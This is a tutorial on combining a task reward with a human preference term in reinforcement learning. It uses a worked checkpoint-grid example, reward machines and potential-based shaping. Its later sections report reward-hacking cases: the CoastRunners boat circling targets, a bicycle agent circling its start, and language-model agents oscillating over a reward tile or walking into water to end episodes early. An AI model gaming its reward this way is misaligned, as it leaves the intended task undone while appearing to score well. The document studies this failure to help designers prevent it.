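# Balancing a task objective against human preferences in reinforcement learning agents

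## Two objectives in one agent: the basic ideas and a worked example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robots, driving software and chatbots. The reward measures success at a task, but often someone also cares how the agent does it. For example, a traveller may want quiet roads even if the trip takes longer, and a patient may want a care robot to press more gently. Such an agent has two objectives, the task and the person's preference, and they can conflict. The agent ignores the preference if it counts for too little, but if it counts for too much or is badly expressed, the agent may keep satisfying it and never finish the task.

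### States, rewards and policies

At each step the agent is in some *state*, such as a position on a map, and takes an *action*, such as a move to the left. The environment then returns a new state and a number, the *reward*. In the standard model, the Markov decision process, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and training means changing the policy so that it earns more reward.

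In many tasks, an *episode* runs from a starting state to a terminal state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, defines a terminal state as one that leads only back to itself and gives no reward. Reaching it therefore ends reward from every other source too, so an agent that could still collect reward elsewhere may delay finishing the task.

What the agent maximises is the *return*: the sum of all its rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less. The *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

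return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The reward for the first move, r₁, counts in full, and the reward for the eighth is multiplied by γ⁷. An agent with γ = 0 considers only its next reward, while one with γ close to 1 will wait a long time for a large reward. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. The two extra steps reduce the value by about 2%, whereas at γ = 0.9 they would reduce it by 19%. Murphy also describes the agent as acting as if the episode had a probability of 1 − γ of stopping at each step. On that reading, γ = 0.9 suits an episode expected to last about ten steps.

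The *Q-value* of an action in a given state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. It is an expected value because both the environment and the policy may involve chance. Once an agent has accurate Q-values for the best policy, it can simply choose the action with the highest one.

### What the agent should do, and how

The *task reward* is the numerical signal that defines the original job, and it can be very simple. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a real robot arm to press a bell, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The arm should come down from above, since a push from the side can tip the bell over. When training left out the human operator's preferences, the arm tended to go for quick contact and often moved sideways near the bell. The task reward doesn't distinguish between good and clumsy approaches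 that succeed, because every successful press earns 1.

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), the task reward specifies what the robot should accomplish, and human feedback adds information about how. The same split appears in agents built on language models. *From Correctness to Preference* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to plan a one-day trip in Tokyo. One user would like a day of museums and another a tour of anime sites. A general reward can score whether either plan is complete and coherent, but which plan is better depends on who asked, so the method uses a second, personal reward alongside the general one in training.

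The *preference term* is whatever represents the person's wishes in training or in the choice of actions. It may be an added reward, a penalty, a constraint or a second policy.

Researchers also use the word "preference" in other senses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) usually uses it to mean a comparison, in which a person picks the better of two pieces of behaviour, as a way of finding out what that person wants. In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026), a preference is a set of weights for the relative importance of safety, time and energy. A driver who asks for a particular lane is expressing something more direct than either, a wish about how the agent behaves on the way to its goal.

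Kaufmann and colleagues limit their survey to agents whose whole objective comes from human feedback. When an agent already has a task reward, human feedback supplies only part of the objective, and someone has to decide how to combine the two.

### Places to visit and places to avoid

*Dynamic Policy Fusion for User Alignment Without Re-Interaction* (Palattuparambil, Karimpanal and Rana, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of preference. A person may want the agent to visit a state, to avoid a state, or to visit one and avoid another. The paper's motorway simulator illustrates all three. The task is to drive through traffic as fast as possible without hitting anyone, for up to 50 steps. One driver likes the third lane, another dislikes the first, and a third has both preferences. An agent trained only on speed and safety, without any lane preference, spent about 11 of its 50 steps in the third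 lane.

*Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (Soni, Thakur and colleagues, 2022) uses a simplified version of Minecraft to illustrate a preference to avoid something. The agent has to deliver a ladder to a target. It can pick up a plank and craft a ladder from it, or it can enter a storage area, take a broken ladder and repair it. The user wants the agent to stay out of the storage area. Both plans complete the task, so the preference only has to determine which one the agent chooses.

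Preferences for avoiding a state and preferences for visiting one behave differently once the agent has a goal to reach. An agent that has delivered its ladder without entering the storage area has satisfied the user completely and gains nothing by continuing. A preference for visiting a state has no such natural stopping point. The driver who likes the third lane presumably wants to spend as much time in it as possible, while someone who asks a delivery robot to pass by the front desk wants it to do so once. An agent that receives only "this state is good" cannot tell these two preferences apart.

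Some preferences fit the scheme only loosely. *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) is a set of simulated care tasks, such as feeding and scratching an itch. It describes a person's preferences by how hard the robot touches them, how fast it moves and how many separate contacts it makes. One can treat a range of force as a kind of region to stay in. The number of contacts is harder to fit, because it depends on what has already happened as well as where the robot is now.

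### A grid with a checkpoint

Palattuparambil and colleagues also use a navigation task in which someone wants the agent to visit a checkpoint before it reaches its target. A smaller version of that task keeps the arithmetic easy. An agent on an open grid must move one cell left, right, up or down at each step. It starts at S (0,0), the goal G is at (8,0), and the checkpoint C is at (4,1).

```
y=1   .   .   .   .   C   .   .   .   .
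y=0   S   .   .   .   .   .   .   .   G
x=    0   1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8
```

Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The preference term is 1 each time the agent enters the checkpoint, and the *preference weight*, λ, multiplies it, so each entry gives a reward of λ. All other moves give no reward. The discount factor is 0.9, as in Nayak and colleagues' work on a robot that also has to drive to a goal.

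The shortest route to the goal takes 8 moves. The checkpoint lies 5 moves from the start and 5 from the goal, so the shortest route through it takes 10. The agent should visit the checkpoint once and then go to the goal.

| Route | Moves | Return from the goal | Return from the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 8 | 0.9⁷ = 0.478 | 0 |
| One visit, then the goal | 10 | 0.9⁹ = 0.387 | 0.9⁴ × λ = 0.656λ |

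The two routes can share their first four moves, which take the agent to (4,0), directly below the checkpoint. There it must choose between moving right and moving up. If we count only the task reward and discount from that cell, moving right has a Q-value of 0.9³ = 0.729, because the goal is four moves away. Moving up has a Q-value of 0.9⁵ = 0.590, because reaching the goal that way takes six moves. An agent with no preference term therefore always moves right.

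The wanted behaviour therefore reduces the agent's task return by about a fifth, and whether that is acceptable depends on what the preference is for. *IncentRL* (Wu, Kang and Yin, 2026) distinguishes preferences that serve as guidance from preferences that are an additional requirement. Guidance should help the agent learn the original task without changing which route is best, whereas an additional requirement may change the best route. The checkpoint is an additional requirement, because an agent that still takes the 8-move route has failed to do what the person asked.

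Following human preferences can also help an agent complete its task. In the experiments of Nayak and colleagues, people favoured short, smooth paths that stayed well clear of obstacles, and such paths also help an agent reach its goal. Adding the learned preference to the task reward raised the share of runs that reached the goal without a collision from 67.5% to 77.5%, although the comparison was small, with 30 runs for each method. The two objectives conflict when the preference is like the checkpoint, where every step towards one objective delays the other.

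### What domination means

*Domination* occurs when an agent's behaviour serves one objective and largely or wholly gives up the other. Either objective can dominate.

When the task dominates the preference, the agent on the grid walks straight to the goal, even though the preference is part of its reward. Suppose λ is 0.1. At (4,0), moving up is now worth 0.1 + 0.590 = 0.690, less than the 0.729 for moving right. The agent passes one cell below the checkpoint and never enters it. This failure is easy to miss because the agent's behavior is optimal under the task reward alone.

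When the preference dominates the task, the agent goes to the checkpoint and repeatedly steps off and back on. Reaching the goal gives a reward only once and ends the episode, whereas entering the checkpoint gives one every time, so with a large enough λ, circling yields more total reward than finishing. Palattuparambil and colleagues describe this outcome for their navigation task, with the agent visiting the checkpoint indefinitely.

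In the experiments, episodes lasted at most 20 steps, and a program that counted visits stood in for the person. An agent trained on the task alone reached the target in every episode and spent, on average, 0.085 steps in the preferred region. An agent trained on the preference alone spent 6.5 steps there and reached the target in fewer than 1% of episodes. A third agent, trained on an equal mix of the two rewards, spent 9.6 steps in the region and never reached the target, so equal weights did not give the two objectives equal influence on its behaviour.

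Domination can also be partial. On the motorway, an agent that had learned only to keep out of the first lane always did so, but it crashed in nearly three of every four episodes, compared with about one in nine for the agent trained on speed and safety. It still earned some task reward, but much less than the other agent.

The problem can also arise without human preferences. One known result of badly specified reward functions, according to Kaufmann and colleagues, is an agent that collects intermediate rewards without achieving the actual goal. A checkpoint that gives a reward of λ is such an intermediate reward, even if it started out as a reasonable request.

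### Where the two objectives can meet

A designer can combine the task and the preference in the reward, in a constraint or in the policy.

To combine the two objectives in the reward, designers add the preference term to the task reward, as in the grid example, and train the agent on the total. Hinckeldey and colleagues do this with their care robots, and Nayak and colleagues with their driving robot. The approach relies on what Murphy calls the reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal or purpose can be expressed as maximising a running total of a single number. Murphy notes that whether this is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes.

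A constraint leaves the task reward unchanged and makes the preference a condition on acceptable behaviour. On the grid, the agent would look for the fastest route that passes through the checkpoint. Palattuparambil and colleagues mention that personalisation can be viewed as constrained reinforcement learning, but they use a different approach.

They combine two policies. The *task policy* is trained on the task reward alone, and the *preference policy*, which they call the intent-specific policy, is trained on human feedback alone. In *policy fusion*, the agent chooses actions by combining the probabilities that the two policies assign to them. In the "dynamic" version, the balance between the policies shifts while the agent acts. The existing task policy does not need to be retrained. In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and colleagues also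 work on a trained agent, adjusting its action probabilities towards fairer outcomes without changing the underlying policy.

The boundaries between these places are not sharp. Mo and colleagues add the operator's preference to the calculation that updates the robot's policy during training. They do not change the robot's reward of 1 for pressing the bell or build a separate preference policy.

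## Why an agent circles the checkpoint and never reaches the goal

The grid with the checkpoint is small enough to work out exactly when adding the preference term to the task reward fails.

### When circling is worth more than finishing

The agent first enters the checkpoint on its fifth move. If it steps off and straight back on, it enters again on its seventh move, its ninth, and so on. Every entry gives λ, but each counts only 0.9² = 0.81 times as much as the one before, because it comes two moves later. Seen from the start, circling for ever is worth

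0.9⁴λ × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 0.6561λ / 0.19 ≈ 3.45λ

The direct route is worth 0.4783 whatever λ is. Circling overtakes it when λ passes 0.4783 / 3.45, or about 0.1385.

The route the person wants, which visits the checkpoint once and then goes to the goal, has a return of 0.3874 + 0.6561λ. This also exceeds the direct route's return when λ is above about 0.1385. The table gives the return for several values of λ.

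| λ | Straight to the goal | One visit, then the goal | Two visits, then the goal | Circling for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.478 | 0.453 | 0.433 | 0.345 |
| 0.1385 | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.478 |
| 0.15 | 0.478 | 0.486 | 0.492 | 0.518 |
| 1 | 0.478 | 1.044 | 1.501 | 3.453 |

As λ rises from 0.138 to 0.139, it crosses the switching point, and the best policy changes from taking the direct route to circling the checkpoint forever. Visiting the checkpoint once is never the only best choice. Each circuit returns the agent to the same cell with the same future ahead of it, so if a second visit was worth the delay, a third is too.

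A weight of 1 is about seven times the switching value, even though it looks like an even balance. Palattuparambil and colleagues trained an agent on an equal mix of the two rewards, and it was in the preferred region on nearly every second step. A two-move circuit would produce about the same result, although their map and rewards differ from the ones here.

Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the "positive circuits" problem. A positive circuit is a loop of states that yields net positive reward on each pass, so an agent can collect more reward by repeating it than by finishing the task. They found at least one such loop in most of the reward models they built from people's feedback.

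### Why no weight produces exactly one visit

The two thresholds coincide because of three distances in the grid's layout. The goal is d = 5 moves from the checkpoint, the detour adds m = 2 moves to the direct route, and the shortest circuit from the checkpoint back to itself takes k = 2 moves.

It is easiest to count from the moment the agent enters the checkpoint. If it then goes to the goal, it gets λ now and 1 after d moves, worth λ + γᵈ. Had it skipped the detour, it would have reached the goal m moves sooner, for a value of γᵈ⁻ᵐ. The visit is worth making if

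λ > γᵈ(γ⁻ᵐ − 1)

Now suppose the agent makes one more circuit before it leaves. It gains another λ after k moves, but it also reaches the goal k moves later, so the total is λ + γᵏλ + γᵈ⁺ᵏ. Leaving at once is better if

λ < γᵈ(γ⁻ᵏ − 1)

Visiting the checkpoint once and then going to the goal is better than every other plan when λ lies between these two bounds. With the grid's numbers, both bounds equal 0.9⁵ × (0.9⁻² − 1) = 0.1385, so no value of λ lies between them.

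A gap exists only if m is smaller than k, meaning the first visit delays the goal by less than each repeat visit does. If a repeat takes no more time than the first visit, any weight large enough to bring the agent to the checkpoint is also large enough to keep it there.

On an open grid, a checkpoint off the shortest route can never meet this condition. If the cells are coloured like a chessboard, every move changes the colour of the agent's cell, so the lengths of any two routes between the same cells differ by an even number. A detour to the checkpoint therefore adds at least two moves, while stepping off the checkpoint and back on takes exactly two. As a result, no fixed reward per visit will make the agent take the detour once and then go to the goal.

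A checkpoint on the shortest route is an exception, because m is then zero. If the person had chosen (4,0) instead of (4,1), the agent would walk straight through to the goal for any λ between 0 and 0.154. This achieves little, because the agent would have taken that route anyway.

Making the circuit longer also opens a gap between the bounds. If one-way passages force the agent to take six moves to get back to the checkpoint, the lower bound stays at 0.1385 and the upper bound rises to 0.521, leaving a range that a designer can easily hit. A shorter circuit has the opposite effect. If the agent could stand still on the checkpoint and collect λ at every step, staying there would beat the direct route once λ reached just 0.073. Preferences such as "stay in the third lane" often take this form, rewarding every step spent in the preferred state.

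### The effect of the discount factor

A repeatable reward distracts an agent from its goal more easily when the agent is more far-sighted. Raising γ to 0.99 lowers the switching value on the grid to 0.99³ × (1 − 0.99²), or about 0.019, a seventh of its earlier value.

A weight of λ = 0.1 is too small to have any effect at γ = 0.9, and the agent walks past the checkpoint. At γ = 0.99, the direct route is worth 0.93 and circling is worth 4.83, so the same weight keeps the agent from ever finishing. Raising γ can increase the value of the goal to 1 at most, because the agent collects that reward once, but the value of circling grows without limit as γ approaches 1 because the agent keeps collecting rewards.

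Without discounting (γ = 1), any positive λ is too large. Knox and Stone point out that repeating a circuit with positive total reward then yields an infinite return, so the best policy never reaches the goal, however large the reward for reaching it. They note that even at γ = 0.99, a circuit that averages a reward of 0.5 per move has a value of about 50.

Lowering γ helps only up to a point. On the grid, the switching value peaks at about 0.186 when γ is near 0.77, then falls as γ drops further, because a very short-sighted agent hardly values a goal five moves away. Since m and k are equal, the weight at which a visit becomes worthwhile moves with the switching value, so no choice of γ opens a gap between the two.

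### Episodes with a time limit

The calculations so far assume unlimited time, but many experiments stop an episode after a fixed number of steps. This changes which policy is best.

Suppose the episode on the grid lasts 20 moves, and the agent can see how many are left. It can enter the checkpoint on moves 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15, and then walk to the goal, arriving on move 20. After the entry on move 15, leaving for the goal is worth 0.9⁴ = 0.656, while staying for two more entries, on moves 17 and 19, is worth 0.9λ + 0.729λ = 1.629λ, so the agent leaves if λ is below about 0.40.

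For weights between 0.1385 and 0.40, the agent circles until the last moment and then goes to the goal. Above 0.40, it never reaches the goal. A test that only records whether the agent reached the goal would count the last-moment finish as a complete success, even though the person asked for one visit to the checkpoint and got six, and the trip took twice as long as necessary.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes a simpler case of the same behaviour, called the Last Moment problem. An agent can wait in one state for no reward or jump to a second state for a reward of 1. The second state is a trap that gives a reward of −1 at every later step. An agent that knows the remaining time waits until the final step and jumps, while one that does not know it can do no better than wait throughout. In the paper's experiments, a simulated hopping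 robot that was given the remaining time learned to throw itself forward at the end of the episode to gain a little extra distance.

An agent on the grid that sees only its position cannot plan a last-moment finish either. If it always makes the same choice in the same cell, it must leave the checkpoint after its first visit or circle until time runs out. In 20 moves, a circling agent enters the checkpoint eight times, for a total of 2.81λ. Endless circling would earn 3.45λ, so the short episode makes circling less attractive, and one visit followed by the goal is the best of the fixed choices for a narrow range of weights, from 0.139 to 0.180. With 50 moves, the range shrinks to between 0.1385 and 0.1399.

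Often the time limit is only a convenience for training, and the finished agent will run for longer. For such cases, Pardo and colleagues recommend that the learning algorithm add the estimated value of the last state when the time limit ends an episode, as if the agent had continued. This gives better policies for tasks without a real deadline. On the grid, it would also restore the original threshold, and the agent would again circle endlessly.

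### When the preference is to avoid something

Unlike a reward for visiting a cell, a penalty for entering one gives the agent no circuit to exploit. Suppose the checkpoint reward is removed, and the person wants the agent to stay out of the cell (4,0), which lies in the middle of the direct route. Each entry now incurs a penalty p. The agent can go around through the row above in 10 moves, for a return of 0.387. If it goes straight through, it incurs the penalty on its fourth move, and its return is 0.478 − 0.729p. Going around is better once p exceeds 0.125, and raising the penalty further, even to p = 100, leaves the agent on the same 10-move route.

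The problem arises when every route to the goal crosses the penalised cell, as it does if a wall divides the grid and its only opening is at (4,0). The agent can cross on its fourth move for a return of 0.4783 − 0.729p, or stay on its side of the wall forever for a return of 0. It gives up the goal once p exceeds 0.4783 / 0.729 = 0.6561.

In general, the limit is γ raised to the number of moves between the penalised cell and the goal, which is four here. At γ = 0.99 the limit rises to 0.961, so a far-sighted agent is more willing to accept a single penalty on the way to its goal. But it is also more likely to keep circling for a repeatable reward, so a designer who raises γ to get the agent past the penalty may create a different reason for it not to reach the goal.

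Experiments by Palattuparambil and colleagues show the same difference between visiting a region and avoiding it. An equal mix of task and preference rewards had failed when the preference was to visit a region, but when the preference was to avoid one, the agent reached the target in 89% of episodes and almost never entered the region. Even an agent trained only on the avoidance preference, with no task reward, reached the target in 29% of episodes, presumably because it had no incentive to stay in any particular place.

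Penalties that build up over time create a different incentive, to end the episode by any available means. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained language models to move around small grids described in text. In one, Island Navigation, the agent must reach a goal without stepping into water, and it loses a point for every step. The smaller models treated water like the goal, probably because entering either one ends the episode. Agents that quickly walked into the water lost fewer points than those that wandered for a long time, so training reinforced it. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, learned to reach the goal in one run but not in others.

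### Repetition, scale and ease

An agent can pursue a preference instead of the goal because it can collect the preference reward repeatedly, because that reward is too large, or because that reward is easier to find than the goal. These causes often occur together, but they need different fixes.

In the best-known early case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. Their paper, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, describes the use of shaping, which means giving extra rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn. Their first version rewarded the agent for heading towards the goal but didn't penalise it for heading away, according to a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The bicycle circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.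 The agent earned reward on the half of each circle where it approached the goal and lost nothing on the other half, so it gained more reward with every lap.

In Klassen's numerical example, the agent loses 1 point for every move, gains 100 for reaching the goal, and gains a bonus of 3 for each move in the right direction. A step forward therefore gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so each round trip leaves the agent 1 point ahead. Without discounting, enough round trips will outweigh the 100 points for reaching the goal. If an extra 3 points were subtracted for a step back, each round trip would lose 2 and the agent would do better to go to the goal.

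Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known failures of this kind to rewards that are not "potential-based". A potential-based reward assigns a number to every state and rewards a move according to the change in that number, so the agent loses what it gained by approaching the checkpoint when it moves away again. Such a reward also leaves the best policy for the original task unchanged. That was right for the bicycle, but it would not help with the checkpoint, where the person wants the agent to take a different route.

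The other famous case is an agent that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and the game gives no direct reward for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

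DeepMind (2020) treats the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy from racing to circling. Unlike the agent on the grid, the boat had no separate reward for finishing that these points could outweigh. OpenAI had assumed that the score itself reflected the aim of finishing the race. The boat could keep circling because the targets reappeared, and by the formula above, a longer wait between appearances would have made circling less attractive.

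Even tiny rewards can keep an agent from finishing a task if it can collect them repeatedly. Some of the control tasks that Pardo and colleagues used give a small bonus at every step for staying alive. One of their agents, trained without discounting and unable to observe the time, learned to stay where it was and collect the bonus. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give a similar example of a bicycle that earns a reward for balancing, where the accumulated balancing rewards may outweigh the reward for arriving. A designer therefore has to compare the reward for the goal with the total bonus an agent could accumulate. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.02 per step adds up to 2 over an unlimited ride, twice the value of a goal that gives 1.

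A preference term can dominate the task objective through its scale alone, even if it applies only once. The penalty at the gap in the wall is one example, since the agent would incur it only once. Another is a checkpoint that rewards only the first visit, on a grid where the agent's battery lasts nine moves. The agent can reach the goal in eight moves, but the route through the checkpoint takes ten, so it can't do both, and it gives up the goal once λ exceeds 0.729. With a larger battery, rewarding only the first visit would solve the circling problem, and any λ above 0.1385 would produce the behaviour the person wants.

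When the agent can collect the checkpoint reward repeatedly, however, changing the scale of the goal reward doesn't help. It only changes, in the same proportion, the value of λ at which the agent switches between ignoring the checkpoint and circling it. With λ = 1, a goal reward above about 7.2 stops the agent circling, but the agent then ignores the checkpoint altogether.

An agent learns only from what it has tried, so it matters how easily it can reach each reward. At λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the best policy on the grid is to walk straight to the goal. But the checkpoint is closer to the start, and an agent that moves at random may well find it first. Until the agent has reached the goal once, circling is worth 0.345 and everything else it knows about is worth zero. It may therefore keep circling even though walking to the goal would be better. Lowering λ further would not help, because circling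 would still be worth more than zero as long as the checkpoint reward was positive.

Çağatan and Zhao observed this in a text version of Boat Race, a small grid where an agent is meant to drive laps and earns reward for passing over arrow tiles in the right direction. They trained language models of four sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and all of them ended up stepping back and forth over a single arrow tile. The models found this trick immediately and never tried a full lap.

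Stepping back and forth earns almost as much reward as driving laps. The two larger trained models earned about 22 points from it, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much bigger model with no training on the game, earned 24 by driving laps. On a hidden score for progress around the track, the trained models ended near 0 and the bigger model scored 48. The trained models kept stepping back and forth mainly because they came across that behaviour first. A bonus for more varied output did not get them to stop, and a stronger bonus made their output incoherent.

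A model can also fall into the loop without training on the game. Late in an episode, GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, started moving between two cells, wrote in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth, and kept doing it. The prompts in these tests did not say what the task was. When Çağatan and Zhao told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, still less than half of what Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored without being told the goal.

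## Stating the preference so that it can be completed

A designer first has to decide whether a preference is a hint, guidance that should leave the best route unchanged, or a requirement, which may reduce task reward. "Head towards the goal" was a hint for the bicycle because any path to the goal would have been acceptable, while the checkpoint on the grid is a requirement.

Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, point out that a reward function determines both which behaviour is best and how the agent explores to find it. A requirement should affect which behaviour is best, while a hint should affect only how the agent explores. The bicycle circled because a hint, written as an ordinary reward, had changed which behaviour was best.

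### Once, always, never and before the goal

Requirements also differ in what they ask for over time, and an ordinary reward can express only some of them.

"Never enter this state" is the easiest preference to specify, because a penalty on the state is enough. Soni and colleagues used a large penalty to keep their agent out of the storage area. The trained agent delivered the ladder on all ten maps without going in, while an agent trained on the original reward went in every time. If every route crosses the forbidden state, an agent that gives up the goal is doing what the person asked. A designer who finds that unacceptable should treat the preference as a cost with a limit.

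"Always stay in this region" also depends only on the current state, but it matters whether the designer rewards the agent for being inside the region or penalises it for being outside. Suppose the person wants the agent to stay in the top row of the grid until it steps down to the goal, which takes 10 moves. If every move that ends in the top row earns a reward of λ, the agent takes this route for λ between 0.015 and 0.1. Above 0.1, it stays in the top row forever. If every move that ends in the bottom row short of the goal receives a penalty of p instead, the agent takes the intended route for any p above 0.017, because waiting in the top row earns nothing.

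The second scheme is the same as the first, except that it subtracts a constant from the reward for every move before the last. The constant matters only because the episode can end. Wu and colleagues note that in a task that never ends, it would lower the value of every policy equally, leaving their ranking unchanged.

"Visit this state once" is harder to express as a reward. On the grid, a circling agent enters the checkpoint on its fifth move and again on its seventh. If it enters from the same cell both times, the state and action are identical, so a reward that depends only on those must be the same both times and can't be limited to the first visit. "Visit this state before the goal" is hard for the same reason, because the value of reaching the goal depends on whether the agent has already visited the state.

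### Adding a flag to the state

The designer can fix this by adding the relevant history to the state as a flag. The flag starts as false, turns true when the agent first enters the checkpoint, and stays true until the episode ends. The agent earns λ only for the move that turns the flag true. The state now consists of the agent's cell and the flag, so the reward again depends only on the current state and action.

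| λ | Straight to the goal | One visit, then the goal | Two visits, then the goal | Circling forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.478 | 0.453 | 0.379 | 0.066 |
| 0.15 | 0.478 | 0.486 | 0.412 | 0.098 |
| 1 | 0.478 | 1.044 | 0.970 | 0.656 |
| 100 | 0.478 | 65.997 | 65.924 | 65.610 |

The agent now visits the checkpoint once and then goes to the goal for any λ above 0.1385, the old switching point, with no upper limit. Circling is always worth 0.387 less than finishing, because the agent collects λ once either way but never reaches the goal if it circles. After the visit, λ no longer affects any decision. From the checkpoint, a step towards the goal is worth 0.9⁴ = 0.656 and a step away is worth 0.9⁶ = 0.531.

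The weight λ also becomes easier to interpret: it is the largest loss of task return, measured at the moment of the visit, that the agent will accept to make the visit. A very large λ is therefore harmless only while the agent can both make the visit and complete the task, which the agent with the nine-move battery could not do.

Soni and colleagues propose this kind of flag as an extension of their system and specify that once it is true it must remain true, "to avoid cycles in policy". If the flag went back to false when the agent stepped off the checkpoint, the agent would earn λ again on every return and would circle as before. Their experiments cover only the preference to avoid the storage area, so they did not test the flag.

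The agent must also be able to observe the flag. Suppose walls surround the checkpoint except on the side facing (4,0), so the agent has to enter and leave through that cell. It should move up from (4,0) the first time and right the second time. An agent that sees only its position and always makes the same choice in the same cell cannot do this. It either walks past the checkpoint or keeps going back into it, even though it gets no reward for later visits.

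A designer can also use the flag to remove λ, by giving the reward of 1 at the goal only if the flag is true. The direct route is then worth 0 and the route through the checkpoint is worth 0.387. This version suits a preference that strictly requires the agent to visit the checkpoint before the goal. However, if something blocks the checkpoint, the agent has no reason to go to the goal. The task is also harder to learn, because the agent receives no reward until it has reached the checkpoint and then the goal.

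### Reward machines and temporal logic

A single flag is the simplest case of a *reward machine*, which Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) describe in *Reward Machines*. A reward machine is a small diagram of stages. It has a finite set of machine states, a rule for moving between them when certain events occur, and a rule for the reward at each stage. A separate labelling function detects the events, such as "the agent is at the checkpoint". For the grid, the machine has two states besides the end:

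| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet visited | Enters the checkpoint | Visited | λ |
| Not yet visited | Reaches the goal | End | 1 |
| Visited | Enters the checkpoint | Visited | 0 |
| Visited | Reaches the goal | End | 1 |

In Toro Icarte and colleagues' example, a robot has to fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on the decorations on the floor. The reward machine starts in one state and moves to a second when the robot picks up the coffee. Reaching the office in the second state earns 1 and ends the episode, while reaching it without coffee earns nothing. Stepping on a decoration in either state ends the episode with no reward. The machine therefore requires the robot to get coffee before reaching the goal and never to step on a decoration, without using weights.

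The agent chooses its actions based on both the environment state and the machine state. The reward depends on history, but the machine state records the relevant part of that history, so ordinary learning algorithms can be applied to the pair. Tracking the machine state also makes the problem larger. With one flag, the grid's 18 cells become 36 combinations, and each further independent flag doubles the number again.

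A reward machine has finitely many states, so it can reward the first three visits and ignore the rest, but it cannot keep an unlimited count. Someone also has to supply the machine, although researchers have developed ways to learn one from experience. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), the earlier methods are fragile when the rewards are noisy.

Linear temporal logic offers a more compact notation for the same kind of requirement. It combines simple statements about the current moment with operators about time. As *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that follow such formulas, defines them, F ("eventually") means that something holds at least once in the future, and G ("always") means that it holds at every step from now on. The operator U ("until") expresses order, and ¬ means "not". With c for being at the checkpoint and g for being at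 the goal, the four requirements are:

| Requirement | Formula | Does the reward need a flag? |
|---|---|---|
| Never enter c | G ¬c | No, a penalty per entry is enough |
| Always stay in c | G c | No, a penalty per step outside is enough |
| Visit c at least once | F c | Yes |
| Visit c before the goal | ¬g U c | Yes |

Formulas can also describe longer plans. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) gives a one-line formula that requires an agent to visit three places in sequence while avoiding a fourth. A program translates the formula into an automaton, a set of stages much like a reward machine, and combines the automaton's state with the agent's own. The translation supplies the flags, so the designer only has to write the formula.

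A formula alone doesn't specify how quickly the agent should satisfy it. In SpecRLBench, the best policy is the one most likely to satisfy the formula. On the grid, a trip that visits the checkpoint twenty times before reaching the goal satisfies "checkpoint, then goal" just as well as a trip that visits it once. If the person also cares about time, the designer still needs to add a discount factor or a penalty for each step.

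Some agents have to work out the stage themselves, using a neural network with memory. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that giving such an agent the exact state of the reward machine removes the dependence on history. It also distinguishes tasks by whether the reward marks the moment the stage changes. A reward of λ at the first visit marks that moment. If the reward comes only at the goal, the agent gets no immediate signal that the visit mattered.

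### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

For a hint, the potential-based rewards of Ng, Harada and Russell give the designer the guarantee needed, that the best policy stays the same. If Φ(s) is the number assigned to state s, called its potential, a move from s to s′ earns the bonus

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole route the bonuses telescope, meaning that each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels. After T moves, the discounted total is

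γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero wherever the episode ends, the total is −Φ(s₀). It depends only on where the agent started, so every policy gets the same amount.

On the grid, a natural potential is minus the number of moves left to the goal, which is −8 at the start and 0 at the goal. Walking straight to the goal earns 8 in bonuses and 0.478 from the goal. Stepping back and forth between the first two cells forever also earns 8 in bonuses, but nothing from the goal. So a loop can earn a positive bonus, as each of the early ones does here. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) corrects the common statement that a loop earns nothing. However, no loop earns more than the agent would have got by doing something else.

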